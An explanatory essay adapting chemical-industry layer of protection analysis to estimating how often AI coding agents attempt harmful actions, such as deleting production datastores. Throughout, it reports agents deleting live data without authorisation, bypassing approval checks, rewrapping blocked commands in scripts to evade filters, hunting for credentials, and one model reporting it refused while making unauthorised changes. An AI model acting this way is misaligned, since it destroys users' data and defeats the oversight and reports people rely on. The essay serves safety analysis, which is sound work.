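# Estimating initiating event frequencies for harmful AI agent actions

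## What an initiating event is in layer of protection analysis

Engineers in the chemical industry use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a particular accident will happen and to judge whether the safeguards against it are enough. The analysis begins with an initiating event, which is the first event in a sequence that ends in harm if nothing stops it. Examples include a pump failing or an operator opening the wrong valve. To estimate the accident's frequency, the analyst multiplies the number of times the initiating event happens per year by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop the sequence.

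The same arithmetic can be used for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own and sometimes try something destructive, such as deleting a database nobody asked them to touch. The difficult number for an agent is the initiating event frequency. The analyst has to estimate how often an agent attempts a harmful action, because nobody can yet look it up the way an engineer can look up roughly how often a pump fails.

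### Where the method comes from

A chemical plant usually has several safeguards against the same accident, such as a control system, an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a relief valve, and a wall around the tank. Project teams used to argue about how many of these a plant needed and how strong each had to be. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the book in which the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defined the method, the loudest or most persistent person occasionally settled the matter.

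The idea of counting layers of protection is older than the 2001 book. In the late 1980s the American chemical manufacturers' association listed "sufficient layers of protection" among the parts of a good safety programme, and in 1993 CCPS outlined a way to count them in a volume on plant automation. Several companies then developed their own versions and compared them at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997, which led to the 2001 book. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the book's principal authors, says that analysts have probably performed several million LOPAs since.

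LOPA puts rough numbers on scenarios already found by other means, such as a hazard and operability study. In that study, a team looks for ways the plant could deviate from its design (no flow, higher pressure, reverse flow) and ranks the dangers by judgement. Full quantitative risk analysis goes further than LOPA but takes far more time, so companies keep it for special cases. AIChE's LOPA manual suggests using the method for 10 to 30% of scenarios. Bridges and colleagues regard much of its present use as waste and say its originators had 1 to 5% in mind.

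### The formula, term by term

Each calculation covers one scenario, meaning one cause paired with one consequence:

harm frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling condition probability × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × conditional modifiers

If several causes can lead to the same harm, the analyst does the calculation for each cause and adds the results. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance issued after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives the formula in this form.

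For LOPA, AIChE defines the initiating event as the smallest combination of failures or errors that can start the sequence. The initiating event frequency is the number of times a year that the sequence begins. The British guidance adds that, in practice, an initiating event can be recognised by the demand it places on the protection layers, which are not needed until it happens.

An enabling condition is a state that must already hold for the initiating event to lead to harm. It is neither a failure nor a safeguard. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to keep it from freezing. Suppose the heating loses power once a year. The pipe can freeze only in freezing weather, which Houston has for about one week in 52, a probability of 0.02, so the pipe freezes about 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. (They add a warning, since cold weather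 itself causes some power cuts, and then the two factors are not independent.)

A protection layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of occasions on which it fails to act when needed. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 stays shut one of every hundred times it should open. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by each layer's PFD is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event.

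A conditional modifier is the probability that the defined harm follows once the layers have failed, such as the probability that escaping vapour ignites or that somebody is standing nearby. AIChE places enabling conditions before the release of the hazardous material and conditional modifiers generally after it.

Only the initiating event frequency has a unit, "per year". Every other term is a plain number between 0 and 1, so the product is also a frequency per year, which the analyst can compare with a target. Multiplying two frequencies would give a result in "per year squared", which is not a rate. Suppose that a plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and that the alarm for that failure also breaks once in ten years. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 does not give the frequency with which the two coincide, because that depends on how long a broken alarm stays broken. If technicians test the alarm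 once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the probability that the alarm is broken at any given time is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The cooling then fails while the alarm is broken 0.1 per year × 0.05 = 0.005 times per year, or about once in 200 years.

Some published values are per opportunity instead of per year. AIChE's manual gives one company's value of 10⁻⁴ per lift for a crane dropping its load. At that rate, a crane that makes 500 lifts a year would drop an average of 0.05 loads a year. Most rates for agents will need the same conversion.

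### A tank that overflows

The manual gives the example of a storage tank of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid. The level control fails, the tank overfills, 1,500 kg escapes into the air, and vapour seeps into a nearby building where it could seriously harm up to three people. Control systems of this kind fail about once in ten years, so the initiating event frequency is 0.1 per year. The analyst assumes the building is occupied and the wind blows towards it, and so enters 1 for that factor. Three protection layers remain. An interlock that shuts off the feed pump at high level has a PFD of 0.01. A gas detector that closes a valve and an alarm in the building that shuts off the ventilation each have a PFD of 0.1.

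0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

That is 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 100,000 years. The analyst then compares it with the tolerable frequency, the highest frequency the company will accept for harm of that severity. The company in the example has chosen 10⁻⁵ per year for a toxic release with up to three deaths, so the tank passes with no margin.

Because every value is a power of ten, the calculation only requires adding exponents. The target is five factors of ten. The rarity of the initiating event accounts for one, so the layers must provide the other four. The interlock provides two, and the other two layers provide one each. Bridges and colleagues remark that nobody needs to buy software for this "1+1+2=4 calculation".

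An error in the initiating event frequency carries through to the result, because no later term in the formula corrects it. In the literature that the manual summarises, failure rates for control loops range from once a year to once in a hundred years. At the upper end of that range, the tank would harm people at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, ten times the tolerable frequency, and at the lower end, 10⁻⁶ per year. Leaving out a cause also makes the estimate too low. The manual mentions that a tank can also overflow because somebody unloads into the wrong one, at perhaps another 0.1 per year, which would double the demand on any layers the two scenarios share. Analysts who work in powers of ten typically ignore this doubling and trust that their other values are cautious enough to compensate for it.

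The tolerable frequency is a decision rather than a measurement. *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby, 2018) gives a typical company scale that runs from 10⁻⁵ per year for the most severe consequences to 10⁻¹ per year for the mildest. Under the British guidance, a site with a scenario causing two to ten deaths at 10⁻⁵ per year would still have to show that it had reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

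### Where the generic values come from

The 0.1 for a control loop is a value that companies pick from a published range, guided by their own operating experience and, where data run short, by engineering judgement. AIChE's manual prints such ranges beside the value that an example company chose:

| Initiating event | Range in the literature | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop failure | 1 to 10⁻² per year | 10⁻¹ per year |
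| Cooling water failure | 1 to 10⁻² per year | 10⁻¹ per year |
| Gasket or packing blowout | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ per year | 10⁻² per year |
| Turbine overspeed that breaches the casing | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per year | 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Crane drops its load | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per lift | 10⁻⁴ per lift |

Published frequencies for gasket failure span a factor of ten thousand, and the company chose the most pessimistic figure. It chose the most optimistic figures for turbines and cranes. A generic value is therefore a convention based on some data, and the amount of data varies considerably from row to row.

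The convention comes partly from a rule in the British guidance, which forbids an analyst to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, however good its record looks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this floor comes to 0.088 failures, close to the conventional 0.1.

The value can instead come from a plant's own history. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft annex to the international standard on safety systems, which gives the example of a site that has lost its cooling water once in 15 years. The team rounds this frequency up to once in 10 years. Kazarians and Busby also round up for a vessel that is in use for one month out of 24, from an exact fraction of 0.04 to a LOPA value of 0.1.

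This coarseness is reasonable because the data are sparse. One event in 15 years cannot distinguish a true rate of 0.07 per year from one of 0.1, so a second digit would be false precision. Round values also make it more likely that two teams looking at similar equipment reach the same decision, which was much of the purpose of LOPA. But cautious rounding compounds, so an analyst who rounds three terms up by a factor of 2.5 each gets a result about 16 times too high.

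Bridges and colleagues are more worried about values that people copy from a list and never check against their own site. Their best example is relief valves. Companies that pooled their records found that the valves themselves failed on 0.1 to 2% of demands, but that people had left the shut-off valve beside them closed 1 to 4% of the time, despite a tag saying to keep it open. A later CCPS book therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with a shut-off valve beside it at 0.1 until a site can prove that its own is lower.

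### From pumps to agents

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a trained program that processes text and selects the next action. The software provides tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a connection to another company's service. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A session is one continuous run of the agent on a user's task and may include hundreds of tool calls. Some tool calls trigger a permission prompt, a message that pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses the action. The software can record the instructions, tool calls and results in order in a run log.

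An invented example will serve from here on. A company's coding agents run 200,000 sessions a year, and the harm it fears is that an agent deletes a production datastore, the live data its customers depend on, without authorisation. The terms of the formula carry over like this:

| Term | Overflowing tank | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Level control fails | Agent attempts to delete the datastore |
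| Enabling condition | None credited | Session has access to production |
| Protection layer | Interlock, gas detector, building alarm | Permission prompt, command filter |
| Conditional modifier | People in the building (taken as 1) | No usable backup |

An attempt is a tool call that would cause the defined damage if it ran in a vulnerable environment, whether or not something blocks it. The formula starts from attempts because damage is its result. A count of destroyed datastores already reflects every prompt that somebody refused and every session that lacked access, so multiplying it by the PFDs would credit the same safeguards twice. The count would also go out of date whenever the company changed a safeguard, for example by adding a filter, while the rate of attempts may well stay much the same.

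Attempts are also easier to count than losses because they are far more common. Process engineers know that near misses are valuable but mostly fail to collect them. Bridges and colleagues say a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for each loss, and estimate that the actual number is about two. An agent's blocked attempt is a near miss too, and a complete run log records it without anyone having to report it.

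AIChE's manual treats faulty design and inadequate training as root causes, which affect how often initiating events occur but are not usually initiating events themselves. A flaw in a model's training and an ambiguous user instruction are likewise root causes. Neither places a demand on a safeguard until the agent attempts an action by issuing a tool call.

The manual allows layers that prevent the initiating event, such as a lock on a bypass valve. The rules from Purdue University are stricter and allow only layers that act after the initiating event has occurred. The stricter rule is safer for agents because it avoids double counting. Training against destructive actions, or a standing instruction never to touch production, has already lowered the attempt rate that the company measures, so listing it as a layer would count its effect twice.

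The tables of initiating events that engineers use have rows for pumps, hoses, lightning and human error, but none for AI agents, and adding one would be difficult. A failure rate for pumps is useful because next year's pumps will be much like last year's and do much the same work, and the manual's values are based on a constant rate. But developers replace AI models within months, and a new tool or a reworded instruction can change how a company's existing model behaves. Agents' work also varies. An agent that tidies up old servers has many more chances to delete something important than one that writes documentation, so a single rate for "coding agent" would average over very different jobs. Engineers also broadly agree on what counts as a pump failure, but two companies counting destructive attempts by agents could easily count different things.

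Even for hardware, the British guidance advises analysts to prefer data from the operation under review, because manufacturers may test components in idealised conditions and performance on site may be considerably worse. A developer's published test results for a model deserve the same caution.

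## Defining which agent actions count

Two people counting harmful actions in the same run log will reach the same count only if they use the same written definition. Writing that definition is difficult because an agent's harmful actions can look exactly like its ordinary work. For example, an agent might delete a datastore by accident in one session and because the task requires it in another.

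A workable definition states an action, a target, a missing authorisation and a consequence, and a tool call counts only if it meets all four. For the invented company, the definition could look like this:

| Part | Question for the reviewer | The invented company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What would the tool call do? | It would delete or overwrite stored data, however the agent worded it |
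| Target | What would it do that to? | A datastore on the company's list of those serving live customers |
| Missing authorisation | Had a person asked for it? | Nobody entitled to do so had asked for this deletion of this datastore |
| Consequence | What would follow if nothing stopped it? | Live data would be gone, and the agent's tools could not bring it back |

The definition specifies the target because the count would otherwise include large numbers of deleted temporary files. It also requires that the deletion be unauthorised, which excludes old datastores that the company retires on purpose.

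The definition uses a yes-or-no threshold for a call's consequences, because people find it harder to agree on degrees of harm. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, injected harmless errors such as a missing file, and labelled the unsafe things the agents did to get round them. Their codebook lists inclusions, exclusions and near misses for each of 13 behaviours. For example, it puts advising the user to loosen a file's permissions in a different category from loosening them directly. After a blind check by reviewers, the team completely rewrote its severity guidance, broadened one category and split another. The experts and the model that did the bulk labelling then agreed on 96.5% of behaviours but only 89.2% of severity ratings.

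A company should run the same kind of check on its own definition before counting anything, and the reviewers must label independently. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person check all 487 records in their catalogue of publicly disclosed events. That person could see the original labels, so the paper reports no agreement figure.

### What counts as authorised

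Reviewers are likely to argue most about authorisation. Anthropic had to write rules for the same judgement when it added an "auto mode" to its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats the user's request as setting what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It does not treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as authorisation to act.

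Anthropic also looked at dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Human reviewers can easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to require reviewers to quote the words that authorised the action, and to accept the quotation only if it covers both the action and its target.

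The rule also excludes instructed actions that turn out badly. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on simulated customer-service and IT-support tasks and compared the database before and after each run. If an agent incorrectly edited the record it was supposed to edit, Khurdi counted that as a task failure, and scored damage only when the agent changed something outside the task's scope.

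Whether the software requests approval before a call runs is a separate enabling condition that enters the formula later.

### Planned, attempted and succeeded

Jha and colleagues labelled each harmful behaviour by how far it got. A behaviour is planned if the agent proposed or decided on the action, attempted if it invoked a tool or command that could cause the harm, and succeeded if the log shows that the action completed or had an observable effect. A fourth label, insufficient evidence, covers cases where the evidence in the log is suggestive but inconclusive. A separate field records whether the agent told the user about the behaviour.

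The initiating event begins at the "attempted" stage, the first stage that places a demand on a safeguard. The choice of stage affects how many events are counted. With one model, between 74% and 98% of plans became attempts, depending on the software around the model, and between 58% and 85% of attempts succeeded.

Preparatory steps do not count as attempts. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. Only the delete command counts as an attempt, because the first two steps could not have destroyed anything.

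Reviewers should label the agent's actions and ignore its description of them. Khurdi found that in 12 of 16 runs of one task, the model Llama 3.3 70B made a change it was not supposed to make but reported that it had refused. A reviewer who read only the final messages would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

Comparing the database before and after a run exposes this kind of false report but misses blocked attempts, which change nothing. For those, the reviewer has to work out what the call would have done in a vulnerable environment. Almost any command is destructive in some imaginable environment, so the reviewer should keep the session's files and settings as they were and assume only that the agent had access to production, nothing stopped the call and no backup existed. Access, safeguards and backups each have their own term later in the formula, so assuming the worst about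 them here does not double-count them.

The definition also needs a rule for repeated attempts. When auto mode blocks a call, it returns the reason and lets the agent try another way, stopping it only after three denials in a row or 20 in the session. One bad decision can therefore produce several tool calls. Kumar and colleagues merge all reports of the same event into one record, and the invented company can similarly count all attempts on one datastore in one session as a single initiating event. It should still record the number of attempts, because each one gives the command filter another chance to fail.

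Some cases will stay doubtful. The simplest way to handle them is to calculate the result twice, once counting all of them and once counting none. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with records where it was debatable whether the agent had acted at all. Of the records they coded as agent actions, 33% involved real harm. That share ranged from 27% to 42% when they resolved every disputed case one way or the other.

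### Two kinds of irreversibility

Khurdi distinguishes two senses in which people call an action irreversible. The first is that the available tools cannot undo it, as when the agent deletes a record or sends a message to somebody outside. The second is that the agent bypassed an approval that nothing done afterwards can supply, even though the tools can easily undo the change itself.

Khurdi's main example of the second kind is a task with two parts: reopening an incident, which is allowed, and moving a planned change forward, which requires approval from a Change Advisory Board (a committee that reviews changes to IT systems). No approval is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident and stop. Moving the change forward only edits a field, and his own inventory of tools rates that edit as reversible. He still scores it as irreversible damage, because resetting the field does not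 undo the fact that the agent bypassed the board.

One objection is that this reading makes almost any unauthorised change irreversible, so the word excludes little. In LOPA, which kinds of irreversibility count depends on the harm in the scenario. The invented company fears losing customer data, so it needs only the first kind and does not count an agent editing a production setting without approval. A bank whose regulator requires sign-off on every production change may regard bypassing that sign-off as a harm in itself, and should then analyse it as a separate scenario with its own frequency.

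The tool's name doesn't reliably indicate either kind. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 customer cases that had nothing to do with its task. The run still scored "low" for severity because the rating was set for the tool, regardless of how often the agent used it.

### Why a list of dangerous commands fails

Coding agents delete temporary files and rebuild test databases as part of normal work. Defining the event as any use of certain commands, such as those that delete files, drop databases or tear down servers, would therefore overcount harmful actions, although it would be much easier.

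It also undercounts. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. A user reports a broken search feature in a demo application. The project's documentation mentions that testing and production share a database, and the test setup recreates one of its tables. An agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work therefore deletes 1,206 production records. In a matched control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command leaves the production records intact.

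A sensible list of dangerous commands would leave out "run the tests", because including it would flag most coding sessions. The four-part definition can distinguish a dangerous test run from a harmless one because the reviewer looks up which database the tests were connected to.

An agent can also put a listed command in an unlisted form, for instance by writing it into a file and running the file. Anthropic has its classifier judge the real effect of a call, which includes evaluating the contents of such a file and treating several chained commands as one action. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in safeguards that match the form of an action. These safeguards let more harm through when the researchers changed only the form.

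Khurdi instead lists the changes that each task permits and counts any other change to the database as unauthorised. This catches damage that nobody foresaw. The simulation's built-in checks covered only the fields relevant to the task, and on the approval task they passed 21 of 58 damaged runs as successes. The drawback is the work of getting each list right, because leaving out a legitimate change produces false reports of damage, and permitting too much lets real damage go uncounted.

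Nobody could write such a list for each of 200,000 sessions. For a single harm, though, the company needs only a list of its production datastores and a list of approved deletions. Any call that would remove data from one of those datastores and isn't an approved deletion is a candidate.

### Splitting events by cause

A single total of attempts is enough to give last year's frequency, but predicting next year's requires some idea of why the attempts happened, because different causes grow with different kinds of activity. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The right-hand column below is an inference about what would make attempts for each reason more frequent.

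| Reason | What happens | Likely to rise with |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve | Vague requests and obstacles in the agent's way |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | Production resources that resemble test ones |
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in a file or web page redirect the agent | The amount of outside content the agent reads |
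| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | A change of model, more than the volume of work |

Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice, and tuned the classifier to the first two.

The triggers in its incident log are ordinary. One agent hit a login error and began searching through settings and configuration files for other credentials. Another prepared to post a script on an outside website to share it for debugging. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, a third agent retried it with an option that skips the check. A user told a fourth to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job on the cluster with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to somebody else.

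The invented company would count none of these, because none of them targets a datastore. The search for credentials still matters to the company, since an agent that finds a production password has gained the access needed for a later deletion.

Causes also overlap in the "cancel my job" case. The agent was overeager in going ahead without asking, and it may have mistakenly picked the wrong job. When causes overlap, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the request was unclear. Their scheme has nine root causes, including untrusted instructions, goal overreach, wrong target and disregard of an explicit instruction. When a model relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it assigned the same root cause to 55 of them, giving a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance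 and 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the nine, "unchecked authority", is unsuitable for LOPA. It covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit. That describes a missing safeguard, and the formula already has terms for safeguards. A company using the scheme should relabel those cases by what the agent got wrong.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found causes hard to agree on. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, they studied 20,574 real coding sessions and labelled what went wrong separately from why. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes agreed on the symptom 79% of the time and on the cause 65% of the time. Models had trouble with the same labels, which the team took as a sign that the judgement itself is difficult. Their symptoms are useful because a reviewer can check the transcript for whether the agent broke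 a rule the developer had stated, misread what the developer wanted, or went beyond the task on its own initiative. Their counts are less useful here because they include only episodes in which the developer objected, and so omit attempts that nobody noticed.

Given this level of agreement, the event definition should not include the cause. If a reviewer then confuses an overeager deletion with a mistaken one, they assign the event to the wrong cause, but the total is still correct. A few broad causes will also work better than nine narrow ones, especially for a company with only a handful of events.

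### Where the event ends and the safeguards begin

Since blocked attempts are included, the company should count attempts before they reach any gate. A gate is anything outside the agent that can stop a call, such as a permission prompt, a command filter, auto mode's classifier or a database that rejects the agent's credentials.

It is harder to decide whether the model's own restraint counts as a safeguard. When Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents through the Replit scenario, both asked for permission instead of proceeding. If that restraint is treated as a safeguard that worked, the initiating event has to begin earlier, when a deletion looked like a way forward, and restraint becomes a factor applied to the event's frequency.

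This has some appeal, since a company that changed models would need to replace only one factor. But it is hard to find moments in a log when an agent might have deleted something and did not. Restraint also fails the test of independence, because the misunderstanding that leads an agent towards a deletion also makes the deletion look safe. Wang and colleagues had a model read 164 sessions in which two agents had caused harm, and it found none where the agent had named the hazard in its own text before acting.

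So restraint belongs in the frequency, and analysts should not also credit it as a layer. Suppose the invented company's agents reach 200 such moments a year and hold back in 90% of them, leaving 20 attempts in the logs. An analyst who has read that the model declines 90% of the time adds a layer called "model refuses", with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, and calculates that 20 × 0.1 = 2 attempts a year reach the command filter. The true number is 20. The analyst has applied the 90% twice and underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

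For the same reason, the frequency should include the effect of warnings that the agent reads before it acts. Auto mode scans incoming text for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. The warning can keep the agent from making an attempt, but it cannot block an attempt once the agent makes it. The drawback is that the company must re-estimate the frequency whenever it changes the model, its standing instructions or its warnings.

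### Three cases

All three cases below come from the invented company.

A developer asks an agent to get some failing tests to pass. The agent issues a command to drop and rebuild the orders datastore, using a settings file that is named "staging" but points to production. The command filter rejects it. The agent then puts the same command in a script and runs it, and the filter rejects that too. The reviewer records one initiating event with two tries, classifies it as attempted but not succeeded, and gives the cause as wrong target. The reviewer counts the event even though no data was lost and the agent's closing message mentions only "a permissions problem".

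An administrator tells an agent to delete the production datastore of a discontinued product and gives its exact name. The agent deletes it, and a week later the finance department finds that it still needed the records. The action, the target and the consequence all fit the definition, but the administrator had authorised the deletion, so the reviewer does not count it. The loss belongs to a scenario that starts with human error. If the agent had also deleted a second production datastore with a similar name, that deletion would count.

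A developer asks an agent to reduce storage costs. The agent plans to delete a production datastore that few people use, asks the developer for permission, and is refused. The reviewer labels the deletion as planned and does not count it. If the agent had instead issued the deletion and triggered a permission prompt to the developer, the reviewer would have counted an attempt, even though the developer would have noticed little difference.

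## Choosing the unit of exposure and weighting by task

An analyst converts a count of attempts into a frequency by dividing it by the exposure, the amount of activity that produced the attempts. Exposure for agents can be measured in tool calls, sessions, hours of running time or calendar years. The formula uses attempts per year, but last year's total is a poor forecast for a company whose use of agents is growing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. An analyst can forecast more safely by estimating a rate per session or per tool call and multiplying it by the number expected next year.

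### Converting between units

Suppose for the moment that the invented company's agents make 15 attempts a year on production datastores. The same 15 attempts can be written in four ways:

| Unit | Exposure in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 15 |
| Session | 200,000 | 1 in 13,300 |
| Tool call, at 40 per session | 8 million | 1 in 533,000 |
| Agent-hour, at 3 minutes per session | 10,000 | 1 in 667 |

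The company knows how many sessions it ran, but the last two rows depend on assumptions. The estimate of 40 tool calls per session is based on Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns (a turn is one user prompt and the work that follows it), and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Multiplying these figures gives only a rough estimate, since a few very long sessions can pull the true average far above 40.

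Some teams make far more calls per session. *RECEIPT* (2026) reports on six developers whose 107 interactive Claude Code sessions contained 91,469 tool calls, or about 855 each, including calls by sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts). At that rate, the invented company would make 171 million calls a year, and its 15 attempts would equal one per 11.4 million calls. Applying the table's rate of 1 in 533,000 to those 171 million calls would predict about 320 attempts instead of 15.

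Converting sessions to hours requires the average session length, which is hard to find. *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses telemetry from Claude Code, gives a median session length of one minute, with 8 minutes at the 95th percentile, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th (jellyfishresearch). The average is therefore between about one and six minutes, not counting time from the longest 0.1% of sessions. On that basis, 200,000 sessions would total roughly 3,300 to 20,000 hours.

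Some published percentages cannot be converted into any of these units. Tang and colleagues class 2.87% of their failure episodes as operational errors, such as malformed commands or checks run against the wrong target. Because this percentage is a share of failures, multiplying it by 200,000 sessions does not estimate how many sessions contain an operational error.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) has a similar problem, because the share of tasks with at least one unsafe run doesn't determine the share of runs that were unsafe. It ran each model five times on each of 110 tasks, and every model except GPT-6 Astra had at least one unsafe run on most tasks. If every run had the same 13% chance of being unsafe, about half the tasks would have at least one unsafe run. But the result would look the same if most tasks were unsafe in all five runs.

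### How each unit misleads

Tool calls differ in how much harm they can do. Reading a file cannot delete a datastore, and neither could the 2,910 commands in *RECEIPT* that only checked whether a process was still running. If a new model checks its work twice as often, the rate of harmful actions per tool call falls even though the agents attempt as many of them as before.

Retries distort this rate in the other direction. Suppose reviewers find six sessions in which the agent tries the blocked deletion, once in each of five sessions and 20 times in the sixth. Counting every try gives 25 attempts instead of six, even though the 20 tries may come from a single misunderstanding.

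*ShellBench* (2026) shows how much one cause can inflate a count. Of its 53,100 agent runs, 711 failed every criterion of their task, and the paper treats these as cases where the agent left no files to check. For 170 of the 362 safety criteria, every failure came from these runs. They also accounted for most of the apparent difference between harnesses (the software around the model). Average failure rates ranged from 14.5% to 17.5% across harnesses with these runs, and from 14.3% to 14.7% without them.

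A rate per session avoids most of this problem, because the company already counts repeated attempts on the same datastore in a session as a single event.

A forecast based on a session rate can be wrong when sessions change length. Suppose the company again runs 200,000 sessions next year, but each contains 80 tool calls instead of 40. The forecast is 15 attempts using the session rate and 30 using the tool-call rate. The higher figure is probably closer if developers now give the agent two jobs per session, and the lower one is probably closer if the agent does the same job with more checking. The company can compare long and short sessions of the same kind in its logs for some indication of whether attempts increase with length, although long sessions may also have harder tasks.

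Sessions also lengthen unevenly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. A company's typical session could therefore change little while a small group of sessions came to account for much more of the activity.

The number of agent-hours a task takes depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times faster. An agent that makes the same mistakes in less time has a higher rate per hour, although the yearly number of mistakes is unchanged. Agent-hours are also ambiguous when sub-agents run in parallel, because four of them working for 15 minutes could count as 15 minutes or as an hour.

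For the invented company, the session is the most practical unit. The software can count sessions without anyone reading them, and a user's request usually determines the kind of work done in a session. The company should count sub-agents as part of the session that started them, because otherwise a change in how the software divides up work would look like a change in risk. It should also track tool calls per session and re-estimate the rate if that number changes a lot.

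### Weighting by task

Because a single rate would average over very different jobs, the analyst divides sessions into strata, groups of similar tasks, and estimates a rate for each:

yearly frequency = sum over strata of (sessions per year × attempts per session)

The invented company uses three strata and has reviewed logs from a random sample of sessions in each:

| Stratum | Sessions a year | Sessions reviewed | Attempts found | Estimated attempts a year |
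|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 170,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Database maintenance | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 200,000 | 52,000 | 6 | 15 |

The calculation is 20,000 × 2/8,000 = 5 for infrastructure and 10,000 × 4/4,000 = 10 for database maintenance. Ignoring the strata would give 200,000 × 6/52,000, or about 23.

The pooled figure is too high because the company reviewed a larger share of its risky sessions. It read 40% of the infrastructure and database sessions but only 23.5% of the code-editing ones. All six attempts came from strata with a 40% review rate, so each represents 2.5 attempts in the full year, which gives an estimated total of 15. Pooling instead uses the overall review rate of 26%, so each attempt counts as 3.85.

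Reviewing more of the risky work was still sensible, provided the analyst corrected for the oversampling. If the company had spread the same 52,000 reviews in proportion to its sessions, it could have expected to find about four attempts instead of six.

Finding no attempts in the 40,000 code-editing sessions is compatible with a small positive rate, and a proper estimate would give an interval for that rate. Because the stratum is so large, a single attempt among those sessions would have added 4.25 attempts a year to the total.

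The company should assign each session to a stratum by what the user asked for. If a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests and it tries to rebuild a production datastore, the session still belongs to code editing. Moving it to database maintenance would make code editing look safer than it is. The rule must also work for sessions that nobody reviews, since the formula needs the yearly number of sessions in every stratum.

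*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives some evidence that the kind of task matters. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs. On system tasks, they changed the working environment without being asked, for example by installing packages, in up to 53% of runs. Unwanted changes to a program's public interface stayed below 5% almost everywhere. These figures cover different kinds of misbehaviour and are mostly upper ends of ranges, so they do not give the ratio between strata for any one harm. The same models also behaved very differently under different agent frameworks, so a company that uses more than one has a reason to separate sessions by framework too.

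Splitting into more strata helps only up to a point. With six attempts in total, most of a dozen strata would have none, and one chance event could make a stratum look dangerous.

Separate rates also let the company update its forecast when the mix of work changes. Suppose infrastructure and database sessions each grow by half next year, to 30,000 and 15,000, and code editing shrinks to keep the total at 200,000. With the same rates, the estimate rises from 15 attempts a year to 7.5 + 15 = 22.5. A single pooled rate would still give 15, because the total number of sessions is unchanged.

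### What agents do in practice

Changes of this size happen. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or running pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Over the whole period, 56% of sessions went to writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, and 17% to operating software.

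A model categorized each session from its transcript, and Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records. For example, the records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. That would exclude scheduled database jobs, so the invented company cannot use this mix and must count its own sessions.

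The February 2026 study of autonomy covers a wider range of work but uses a different unit, the tool call. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Cosmic, a software vendor, lists the next largest categories from the study's chart as back-office automation at 9.1%, marketing and copywriting at 4.4%, and sales at 4.3%.

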